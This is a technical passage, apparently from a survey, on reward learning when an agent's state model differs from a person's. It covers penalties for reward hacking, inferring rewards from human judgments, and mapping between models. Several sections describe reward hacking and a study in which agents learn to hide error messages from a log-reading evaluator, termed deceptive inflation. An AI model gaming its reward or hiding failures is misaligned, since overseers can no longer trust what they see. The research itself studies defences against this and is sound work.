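Lowering the reward for the whole block also doesn't change which fine state the robot prefers. If an untidy room were worth −6, the robot would tidy up for a reward of −4, and it would still use the bin because that takes less effort.

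Caution works better when it applies to individual fine states. If the person has confirmed that stored toys are worth 1 and the agent assumes the worst about everything else, it stores the toys. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers some evidence for this from language models, where a learned reward often overrates unfamiliar answers. A model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, while one trained on a pessimistic reward did better without the penalty.

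### Staying near the usual mix

The third remedy keeps the reward unchanged and limits how far the agent can change the mix. If the share of discarded toys rises by t, the value of a tidy room falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 5t. This t is also the total-variation distance between the old and new mixes, so if that distance is at most t, the person loses at most 5t. With t = 0.02 they lose at most 0.1, but with t = 0.1 they may lose the full 0.5 they gained from a tidy room.

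The agent will deviate from the reference policy as much as the limit allows. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under a total-variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the agent's reward become more likely than they were under the reference policy. When the reward is wrong, these are the actions the limit was meant to restrain.

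A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the agent's probability for each outcome and q is the reference probability. It is infinite if the agent produces an outcome that never happens under the reference policy, so any finite limit rules out such outcomes. If the household throws the toys away 10% of the time and the agent always does, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

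If the robot's reward is instead reduced by λ times the KL divergence, the robot multiplies the odds of using the bin by e^(0.2/λ). With λ = 0.2, the bin's share rises to 23% and a tidy room is worth −0.16. A tidy room's value stays above zero only if λ is above about 0.25. No choice of λ makes the robot store toys more often than the household does, because the lifted reward gives it no reason to. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a KL penalty also fails to mitigate errors in a reward if very large errors are common enough.

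### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues give a condition under which staying near a reference policy guarantees an improvement. They call a stated reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

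An averaged coarse reward is a correlated proxy for the true reward under the policy that supplied its weights, unless every block has the same average. The square of their correlation, r², is the share of the true reward's variance that lies between blocks. If the household's room is tidy half the time, the average true reward is 0.25 and r is only 0.23, because most of the variance is inside the blocks and comes from what happened to the toys.

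Let Δ stand for a policy's improvement over the reference policy in average reward, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

Δ_true/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (Δ_proxy/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² is Σ (p − q)²/q, where p and q are the shares of time that the new and reference policies spend in each state-action pair. The proof uses the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. This difference has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a change in the shares can shift its average.

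The table applies the bound to three ways of keeping the room tidy all the time, leaving effort aside:

| Plan | Stated reward | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix of storage and bin | 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Always store | 0.5 | −0.36 | +0.75 |
| Always throw away | 0.5 | −15.4 | −4.25 |

The lifted reward gives all three plans the same score. The bound shows that tidying more often in the usual way is safe, and it gives a strongly negative figure for the bin. But it also gives a negative figure for always storing the toys, the best of the three plans, because it penalises departures from the usual mix in either direction. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some problems no policy has a positive guaranteed change, even though at least one policy improves both rewards.

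### Experiments with a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of penalty in five simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In traffic control, the stated reward is average speed, but the true reward is commuting time. An agent that maximises speed blocks the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely. In pandemic control, the stated reward leaves out the political consequences of restrictions, and in glucose control it puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The other two tasks involve a chatbot trained on a weak reward model and a grid world in which a robot can make dry tomatoes look watered.

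Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A second neural network estimates these changes by learning to tell the agent's experience from that of the reference policy. The usual method penalises only changes in the choice of action. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method:

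| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
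| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. For glucose, penalising action changes prevented most of the harm but did not improve on the reference policy, because slightly smaller doses of insulin add up to dangerous glucose levels over time. Penalising changes in the states visited achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task, the same penalty achieved only 11%. (For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and only the choice of divergence differs.)

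These results are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best penalty weight required knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point this out and propose a method that combines a reference policy with pessimism. They train the agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the stated one, and choose the correlation by worst-case performance. The table compares their method with ORPO, on a scale set by the reference policy:

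| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case reward improved in all four tasks, as expected from a method that optimises it. The true reward improved in two and fell in the other two. Liu and colleagues warn that a very broad set of possible rewards makes the agent overcautious. When they assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, the true reward rose to 16.5 in traffic and 3.7 in the pandemic task. This assumption helps only if someone has already listed the right features, and people who describe their wishes in coarse states usually haven't.

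Opryshko and colleagues tested in four grid worlds whether any penalty weight would rank the best policy above both a safe but limited reference policy and a reward-hacking one. With the chi-squared penalty and slightly randomised policies, such a weight existed in 60% of runs in one grid world and in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the other three.

Their alternative screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. The agent simulates training with and without the experience, and rejects it if the resulting policy looks worse by the agent's current estimates of reward and value. In all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed almost as well as training on the true reward. But it needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it can fail if the agent's estimates already include the flaw. For example, an agent that has learned from the lookup that discarded toys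 are worth 0.5 would have no reason to reject an experience of throwing them away.

### When the reference policy is itself a guess

An agent rarely knows exactly what people would do in every situation, so its reference policy is usually a model that predicts their behaviour. Cohen and colleagues show that this weakens a KL limit. Because training data can't rule out that people would behave in some simple but strange way in a new situation, a careful predictor gives such behaviour a small probability, which the agent can exploit. They prove, for an idealised predictor, that once something simple and unprecedented happens, some nearly reward-maximising policy has a small KL divergence from the predictor, even if people would never behave that way. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly.

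They also tested a language model playing a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern of saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, it did the same less consistently. A separate language model judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-limit agent and 89% with the 20-limit agent. In the tidy room, a total limit of 10 would let the robot throw the toys away with certainty on four occasions.

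Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the imitated people assigns to it. If the correct model is among them, staying near this policy is at least as strict as staying near the people. Where the models differ, the policy's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. The agent asks less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy efficiently for a large model.

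## Recovering the reward from a person whose states differ from the agent's

So far the person has stated the coarse reward, but often the agent has to infer it from what people do or how they judge the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes people's behaviour roughly optimal. Whether behaviour is optimal also depends on the model, and most methods use the agent's model.

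### How a planning error turns into a preference

Suppose a courier plans with the coarse parcel model and so goes fast on both roads. A robot learning from the courier knows that going slow works better on ice. If it assumes the courier knows this too, it has to conclude that the courier likes going fast on ice.

The size of this imaginary preference follows from the Bellman equation. The robot looks for a fine reward r̂ under which the fine transition probabilities give every action the value that it has in the courier's coarse model. This one always does:

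r̂(s,a) = R̄(φ(s),a) + γ Σ_y [P̄(y|φ(s),a) − P_φ(y|s,a)] V̄*(y)

With this reward, the lifted coarse values solve the fine Bellman equation, so r̂ explains everything the courier does. But the second term of r̂ is only the courier's error in predicting what happens next, expressed as a reward. For a homogeneous partition this term is zero, so the difference between the two models does not distort r̂.

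On ice, the courier expects "fast" to succeed with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.5, and success is worth 0.122 more than failure. The robot therefore infers a bonus of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.122 = 0.033 for each fast attempt on ice. On the dry road, where the courier is too pessimistic, it infers a penalty of 0.011.

Most methods allow only for random human error. The standard assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably they choose the better action. With β = 100, the courier goes fast 75% of the time on both roads. The robot would expect someone who only wants the parcel delivered to go fast 88% of the time on the dry road and 8% of the time on ice. To explain the difference, the robot must infer the same bonus and penalty as before.

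A robot that maximises r̂ copies the courier's mistake and loses 0.045 in reward on ice. The loss grows when circumstances change. If winter tyres raise the success rate of "fast" on ice to 0.9, an icy delivery is worth 0.926 under r̂ and a dry one 0.878, so a robot that can choose its route will choose icy roads.

The robot can avoid this mistake by inferring the reward in the courier's model and then planning in its own. The coarse model explains the courier's choices without a bonus, and a robot with the lifted reward goes slow on ice. But the robot has to know the courier's model, including the weights. If it thought the courier expected a success rate of 0.7, it would infer a bonus of 0.011 for going fast on either road. That happens to be harmless here, since only a bonus above 0.025 would change the best action on ice.

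*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024) reviews more than 100 papers on robot learning and describes the general problem. People give guidance based on their own representation of a task, but robots interpret it as if it were based on the robot's representation. Imitation learning, which copies actions without inferring a reward, makes the same assumption.

### Features, histories and beliefs

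Judgments can mislead an agent in a similar way, because people judge what they believe happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a general account of what an agent can learn from such judgments. They describe histories by features, high-level properties the person cares about. In the tidy room from the previous section, the features "toys stored" and "toys thrown away" are enough.

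| Symbol | Meaning | In the tidy room |
|---|---|---|
| λ(h), the ontology | How strongly each feature is present in history h | (1, 0) if the toys are in storage, (0, 1) if they are in the bin |
| r | What each feature is worth to the person | (1, −4) |
| b(o), the feature belief | How strongly the person believes each feature is present after observing o | (0.9, 0.1) after seeing only "tidy" |

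The true return of a history h is λ(h)·r, the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. The person judges the history by b(o)·r, which replaces the true strengths with the person's beliefs about them given the observation o. For "tidy", this judgment is 0.5. It is the same as the averaged coarse reward, with the coarse state as the observation and the weights inside the block as the beliefs.

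Beliefs and true strengths can differ because the person may not have seen everything, or may have seen everything but be unable to assess it, as with a long mathematical proof. Lang and Forré assume that the agent knows the features, the ontology and the beliefs, and that only r is unknown. Their main theory also assumes that people can assign a number to each observation, although an appendix covers people who can only compare two observations.

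The features determine how much the framework assumes. With a single feature called "goodness", it fits any person, but knowing how much goodness each history contains would already mean knowing the return. The approach is useful only if the features and beliefs are easier to learn than the return.

### What the judgments leave open

Let Λ be the matrix whose rows are the feature strengths λ(h) of all possible histories h, and let E be the matrix whose rows are the beliefs b(o) for all observations o. The true returns are then Λr, and the judgments are Er. The agent may know in advance that r lies in some linear space V of possible rewards (V is not a value function here).

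If two rewards in V lead to the same judgments, E sends their difference to zero. Such differences form the kernel of E, written ker E. The resulting returns differ by Λ times the difference between the rewards, so the agent can determine the returns only up to an element of

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Lang and Forré call this set the ambiguity. It doesn't depend on the person's actual reward, so a designer can compute it before asking any questions.

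In the tidy room, a person who sees only "tidy" gives one judgment, and E has the single row (0.9, 0.1). Its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −9). Adding any of these to the true reward leaves the judgment unchanged:

| Reward for (stored, thrown away) | Judgment of "tidy" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −4), the true reward | 0.5 | Stores the toys |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | Throws them away, which takes less effort |
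| (0, 5) | 0.5 | Throws them away |

The lookup corresponds to the second row. More judgments of rooms that merely look tidy can't rule it out, however many people give them.

Locking the bin wouldn't remove the ambiguity either. The robot could then only store the toys, but it still wouldn't know whether storing them is worth 1, 0.5 or 0, so it couldn't tell whether to tidy up at all. The ambiguity would stop mattering only if every available plan kept the household's usual mix of 90% and 10%, because all the rewards in the table give that mix the same value.

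### When the judgments are enough

Lang and Forré call a model of the person complete if the ambiguity is zero. By their completeness theorem, a model is complete exactly when some matrix Z satisfies Λr = ZEr for every r in V. Z then converts the judgments directly into the true returns. The model is complete if the feature strengths of every possible history are a linear combination of the person's beliefs about various observations. If V contains every reward, this condition is also necessary.

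One look into the bin is enough for the tidy room. Seeing the toys there gives the person the belief (0, 1) and the judgment −4. The strengths of a history with stored toys are then

(1, 0) = (1/0.9) × (0.9, 0.1) − (0.1/0.9) × (0, 1)

and the same combination of judgments gives its return, 0.5/0.9 + 0.4/0.9 = 1. The person never has to look into the toy box.

Prior knowledge can replace an observation. In one example, a child named Alice cares about four features of stories: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories determine how much she values each feature. If we already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to exactly the same degree, ratings of three suitable stories are enough.

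In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because security flaws never enter the evaluator's beliefs, the ratings fit any reward for such flaws, including a positive one. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the earlier one. The agent can therefore recover the reward even when people are wrong about individual cases, as long as it knows what they believed and they sometimes recognise each kind of problem.

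The theorem concerns exact judgments. When judgments are inexact, an error distorts the inferred reward more if the person's beliefs are similar to each other. Suppose that instead of looking into the bin, the person sees a room that someone tidied in a hurry and believes (0.85, 0.15). The correct judgment is 0.25. If the person says 0.35, the agent infers that discarded toys are worth −2.2 instead of −4. The same error of 0.1 in judging the toys in the bin would change the inferred value only to −3.9.

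### Beliefs about whole histories

The framework generalises an earlier one from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). That paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In its framework, the person sees only part of what happened, assigns a probability to every complete history that could explain it, and compares expected returns.

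In the later terminology, each transition from one state to another is a feature, and its strength in a history is the discounted number of times it occurs. Let Γ be the matrix of these strengths and B the matrix of the person's probabilities for each history. Then Λ = Γ and E = BΓ, and if every reward is possible, the ambiguity becomes

ker B ∩ im Γ

where im Γ is the set of returns that some reward on transitions can produce. When the person sees everything, the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

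Lang and colleagues first examine what happens if the learning algorithm ignores the person's limited view. It then learns how good each history looks, not how good it is. If observations depend deterministically on the state and the resulting policy isn't truly optimal, they prove that it must show at least one of two faults, provided that the truly optimal policy isn't also among those that look best:

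- Deceptive inflation: compared with the optimal policy, it makes people overestimate its results more, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: it makes people underestimate its results less, but at the cost of a lower true return.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. The robot that throws the toys away has both faults because, compared with storing them, throwing them away raises the overestimate from 0 to 4.5 and lowers the underestimate from 0.5 to 0.

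Lang and colleagues also point out that this problem would not arise if people knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. Such people's judgments would be right on average even if they saw nothing. Someone who knows that this robot always uses the bin would rate a tidy room at −4. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, and people who judge a new robot by their household's habits certainly don't have it.

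They then compared standard learning with a version that accounts for the person's beliefs, using a simulated evaluator who sees only a log file. In one task, the agent installs graphics software and can hide error messages. In the other, it installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent switches on long messages that the evaluator dislikes.

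| Task | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Standard learning | Learning that accounts for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics software | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Graphics software | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Installs openly | Skips the installation (optimal) |
| NumPy | 90% that it installed quietly | Skips the installation | Installs quietly (optimal) |
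| NumPy | 10% that it installed quietly | Installs with long messages | Installs quietly (optimal) |

Standard learning never found the optimal policy, while the version that accounts for the person's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. The second version failed in the first row because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons fit an arbitrarily high reward for succeeding with the messages suppressed. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. Even when beliefs are accounted for, some rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard learning does.

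These tests gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, which no real system would have. But if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Suppose the robot assumes the belief (0.9, 0.1) for "tidy", but the person believes (0.95, 0.05) and answers 0.75. With a look into the bin as well, the robot infers that stored toys are worth 1.28 instead of 1, but still makes the right choice.

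The larger difficulty is that nobody has a probability for every possible history of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggested modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them, and the 2025 framework does this.

### Working without the person's own features

An agent rarely knows which features a person has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that the agent can use different features if its model covers the person's model. Covering means that for every reward the person might have, the agent's model contains a reward that gives the same returns for all histories and the same judgments for all observations. If the covering model is also complete, any reward in it that matches the person's judgments gives the true returns.

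Suppose the robot distinguishes toys in the box, on the shelf and in the bin. Adding the first two strengths gives the person's feature "toys stored", and the third is "toys thrown away". This conversion is a linear ontology translation. It guarantees coverage if it also converts the robot's account of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. For "tidy", the robot could use (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which the translation converts to (0.9, 0.1). The person's reward (1, −4) corresponds to (1, 1, −4) in the robot's features.

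A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the person's own model, and sometimes more. The robot must now infer three values from only two judgments, one for "tidy" and one for the bin. It could raise the value of toys in the box by 1 and lower the value of toys on the shelf by 2 without changing either judgment. To determine all three values, the robot needs either to make another observation or to know that the person doesn't care where stored toys are.

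Lang and Forré analyze this case in a two-by-two grid where a hand should press a button. The evaluator watches from below, so the upper and lower rows look the same. A model that allows any reward for pressing in any state is ambiguous, because a reward of 1 in one state and −1 in its mirror image cancel in every judgment. Restricting the model to rewards that are the same for rotated and reflected scenes removes the ambiguity, even though the model still distinguishes every state.

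Linear translation also appears in the measure of alignment that Bobu and colleagues proposed a year earlier. They score a robot's representation φ_R against a person's, φ_H, by

−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − c × (number of dimensions of φ_R)

where the sum runs over all sequences of states, F is a linear map, and the designer chooses the constant c. The first term rewards representations from which the person's features are easy to recover, and the second discourages irrelevant detail.

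The choice of c can hide the problem of the tidy room. For an untidy room and the two kinds of tidy room, a robot with the single feature "tidy" can't recover where the toys are, and its sum of squared errors is 1. A second feature would remove this error but add a penalty of c, so for any c above 1 the robot that can't tell the bin from the toy box scores better. The formula doesn't include the value of the toys. The measure also doesn't separate what is true of a history from what the person believes about it, so it can't replace the second condition on a translation.

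### Using a foundation model to represent features and beliefs

Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data. One network takes a complete history as input, and its internal activations serve as the feature strengths. A second takes only what the person observed, and its activations represent the person's beliefs. The agent fits a linear function from the second network's activations to the person's judgments, then applies the same function to the first network's activations to score complete histories.

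Nobody has to write out the translation, but one has to exist. The proposal rests on several assumptions:

1. The first network is capable enough to recognise everything the person cares about, and a linear map can recover the person's features from its activations. Work on sparse autoencoders, which convert activations linearly into features that people can interpret, gives some support for this.
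2. The same linear map turns the second network's activations into the person's beliefs, including their mistakes.
3. The observations are varied enough for the completeness condition to hold.
4. The return is a linear function of the person's features.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, as Lang and Forré acknowledge. Suppose the person sees a tidy room and answers 0.5, but the network detects an empty toy box in the corner and infers that the toys are gone. The agent would then assign 0.5 to a state in which the toys were discarded, which is the error it was supposed to avoid. A network that detects more detail makes this problem worse unless it can also represent what the person missed.

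There are three suggested ways to construct the second network. If the person lacks information that they couldn't infer however skilled they were, the first network can also serve as the second, as long as it reads only what the person saw. Otherwise, the second network could be the first network prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. However, a prompt may change what a network writes without changing its activations in the right way, and a weaker network may not have the same blind spots as a person.

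Another problem is that comparisons determine judgments only up to an unknown constant, which can distort the inferred returns because the activations of foundation models aren't normalised. Lang and Forré didn't test the proposal, and recommend starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs are known.

### Asking for guidance in coarse states

Experiments with robots have mostly addressed the simpler question of whether coarse states help the robot choose what to ask a person. In *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance* (2022), Zhang, Bansal and colleagues gave robots two descriptions of each situation. The robot used positions and velocities to control its movements. To choose its questions, it used a list of yes-or-no facts that an expert had written for each task, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball.

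In the first method, trainers rate individual actions as good or bad, and the robot learns from these ratings together with an ordinary task reward. It asks only in coarse states where it has predicted past ratings poorly or has received few of them. In three simulated tasks with an artificial trainer, averaged over five runs, it did about as well as a robot that asked at every step:

| Simulated task | Ratings needed, compared with asking at every step |
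|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 6.2% |
| Moving a gripper to a target | 1.6% |
| Dropping a ball into a hoop | 8.4% |

Six people then trained a real robot on each of the last two tasks. For the gripper, asking the trainers at 13.8% of steps worked about as well as asking at 50%. For the ball, asking at 17% of steps worked better than asking at 25% or 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent questions tired the trainers and led to mistakes.

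The second method infers a reward from people's comparisons of the robot's movements. It cuts the movements into segments wherever the coarse state changes, and people then compare segments whose coarse states differ in only one fact, if possible. In simulation, the cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights reached roughly 0.8 or more in all three tasks, higher than with methods that compared random fragments or whole histories.

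A reward can score 0.8 and still be seriously wrong. In the tidy room, a robot that maximised the reward (−0.42, −1) would never tidy up, even though that reward has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true reward (1, −4). The method also depends on the expert's list of facts. If the list doesn't mention the bin, the robot has no reason to set up the comparison that would reveal the person's preference. Zhang and colleagues note that different trainers probably use different representations.

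### Learning or selecting the coarse states

The coarse states themselves can come from a demonstrator's behaviour. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, study how few coarse states an agent needs to act almost as well as an expert. Ideally, they would minimise

number of coarse states + β × (expert's value − value of the coarse policy)

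where β now sets the importance of performance. They know of no efficient way to do this, so their algorithm minimises a related quantity, which replaces the number of states with their entropy and the loss of value with the KL divergence between the two policies. A function of this quantity is an upper bound on the original objective, although the underlying bound on lost value says nothing once the average divergence reaches one half.

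The paper reports 500 runs of the algorithm on an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms, with β between 0 and 4. The expert followed the optimal policy but chose a random action 5% of the time. With β = 0, the algorithm merged all the states into one on average. Higher values of β produced more states and better performance, and some coarse policies slightly outperformed the expert because they left out its random actions. The paper also extends the method to images from the Atari game *Breakout*.

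This method compresses what the expert does without inferring why. If it learned from the courier, it would merge the dry and icy roads, because the courier treats them alike. The robot wouldn't wrongly learn to prefer ice, but it would inherit the courier's planning error and lose the distinction it needs to correct that error. *Learning discrete state abstractions with deep variational inference* (2020) raises the related objection that the resulting coarse states are generally not a bisimulation, so an agent can use them to represent the policies it trained on but not to plan for new tasks. Its own method forms coarse states by predicting action values instead of the expert's actions. Abel's thesis mentions a follow-up, led by Kavosh Asadi, on learning state maps that transfer between tasks with continuous control.

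Coarse states learned this way may not mean anything to a person. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) instead chooses from a list of yes-or-no concepts that people can understand, such as whether a velocity exceeds some threshold. States with the same answers to all the selected concepts form a block. The algorithm tries to select concepts that keep each action's value similar across the states in a block. If these values differ by at most ε, the value loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman's bound. An error of up to δ in the estimated action values adds at most 4δ to the smallest achievable ε.

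They tested the algorithm on five simulated tasks with six runs each, selecting a quarter of the available concepts. With correct answers to every concept, it earned more than the best of three simpler selection rules in four of the tasks:

| Task | Improvement over the best simpler rule |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 159% |
| Glucose control | 44% |
| MiniGrid (fetching a key and opening a door) | 28% |
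| *Boxing* | 5% |

The method did poorly in *Pong*. When neural networks estimated the answers from images, it did at least as well as the simpler rules, or close to the optimum, in all four tasks tested. In a separate bird identification test, 80 automatically selected concepts performed within 0.6% of the 112 that researchers usually select by hand from a list of 312.

The theoretical guarantee doesn't quite cover these experiments. It requires the algorithm to separate the pairs of states with the largest differences first, but Raman and colleagues relaxed this rule because it was too pessimistic in practice. The version they tested minimises the total difference between states that share a block, which can leave two very different states together.

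The algorithm also takes the reward as given, so inferring the reward before selecting the concepts can hide a mistake. If a robot has inferred the reward (0.5, 0.5) for the tidy room, a concept such as "toys in the bin" makes no difference to its action values, and the algorithm can leave it out. A person who reads the robot's concepts would then see only "tidy" and find nothing wrong. Running the selection on several rewards that fit the person's judgments would reduce this risk, because (1, −4) makes the bin relevant.

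## Building the map between models when none is given

The methods so far assume that someone can supply φ. Lang and Forré's linear ontology translation also needs both sets of features to describe the same histories. But an agent that learns its own model may have states that nobody has matched to the old ones. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

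### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc's method for constructing φ applies to finite models whose states the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol a, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. Both models must use the same motor and sensor symbols, which are the only link between them.

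In the old model, the matrix T_a holds the transition probabilities for motor symbol a, and the matrix A holds the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. T′_a and A′ are the corresponding matrices for the new model. The procedure looks for two probabilistic maps, φ and ψ. φ gives each new state a distribution over old states, and ψ gives each old state a distribution over new ones.

With good maps, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by a detour: translate the new state into old states, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The prediction should be close to T′_a. The reverse detour should reproduce T_a, and translated states should produce the right sensor symbols. De Blanc therefore minimises

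Σ_a [D(T′_a ‖ ψT_aφ) + D(T_a ‖ φT′_aψ)] + D(A′ ‖ Aφ) + D(A ‖ A′ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

The search uses hill climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small changes that lower the total until no such change remains. The old utility U then becomes U′(s) = Σ_x φ(x|s)U(x), the average old utility of the states that s maps to.

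### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

In the best map from ten runs, the end cells match the old end cells, the new second cell matches the old second, and the new fourth matches the old third. The middle cell maps to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The table shows where two possible rewards end up:

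| Old reward | New cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 on the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would expect the first result. The second changes what the agent does. The agent can stand still only at the ends of the corridor, so it has to keep stepping off the second cell and back on to collect a reward there. In the old model it earns 1 every other step, whichever side it steps to. The new model gives it an extra 0.503 for stepping right, so it walks back and forth between the second and middle cells and averages 0.75 per step.

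### What a fractional reward means

The fraction could express doubt about which old cell the agent is in. Suppose the agent had kept its four-cell model and assumed that moves sometimes fail. Walking from the left end to the right end now takes four moves instead of three, so one of them must have failed, and the sensors show that it was the second or third. Looking back, the agent would conclude that after the second move it was equally likely to have been in the old second or third cell, which is almost exactly what φ gives for the middle cell. But more evidence about the corridor can't settle this doubt, because the middle cell isn't one of the old cells.

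The map could also express resemblance. Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, study probabilistic maps under which rewards and transitions agree on average. In their example, the agent has an action that always reaches the goal in one old state, while in another both actions reach it half the time. In a new state, the better action succeeds 80% of the time. The new state matches neither old one, but it behaves exactly like a mixture of the two with weights 0.6 and 0.4, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

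Sorg and Singh prove that when such a mixture is exact, the value of any fixed sequence of actions is the weighted average of its values in the old states. The agent can't choose a separate action for each part of a mixture, so the best achievable value can be lower than the average of the old optimal values. This happens only if the old states in some mixture have different best actions.

Neither reading determines what the person wants. Someone who wanted the agent near the left end might well give the middle cell half the reward, while someone who wanted it outside a shop next to the second cell would give the middle cell none.

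### Local optima, symmetry and cost

De Blanc's hill climbing found several local optima, and ten runs can't show that the best of them is the best possible. Part of the difficulty is that ψT_aφ multiplies two unknown maps. Sorg and Singh's condition on transitions uses only one:

T_aφ = φT′_a

Translating a state between models with the map φ and then acting must give the same result as acting and then translating. This equation is linear in φ, so minimising its squared error is a convex problem, and standard software finds the global minimum in polynomial time. This method matched a counter with about 65,000 states to one with eight in minutes.

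Their method also compares the rewards in the two models, which isn't possible when the new reward is what we're trying to find. They note that another feature can replace the reward, and shared sensor readings are an obvious choice. Some such comparison is essential because the transition equation alone doesn't rule out useless maps. In the parcel example, a map that sends every new state to "episode over" satisfies the equation perfectly.

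No φ satisfies the equation for the corridor, because three moves right from the left end reach the right end in the old model but not in the new one. If the sensors have to match exactly, the map with the smallest squared error turns a reward of 1 on the old model's second cell into rewards of 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125 on the new model's second, middle and fourth cells. De Blanc's objective gives 1, 0.503 and 0, so the values depend partly on how the designer measures error.

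Symmetry creates a different problem. Suppose both models contain a kitchen and a bedroom that look the same to the agent's sensors, and the agent can either stay or switch rooms. Matching each room to itself and swapping the two both give zero error, so a reward for being in the kitchen would end up in the bedroom half the time, depending on the random starting point. An agent that remembered being in the kitchen when it changed models could break the tie by requiring its present state to map to "kitchen", but De Blanc's objective doesn't include this information.

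He deliberately makes the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels the states. This makes sense for a model with no readable labels, but it rules out any check on what the states mean. For example, the map can't separate stored toys from discarded ones if the two kinds of tidy room look the same to the sensors and stay tidy equally long.

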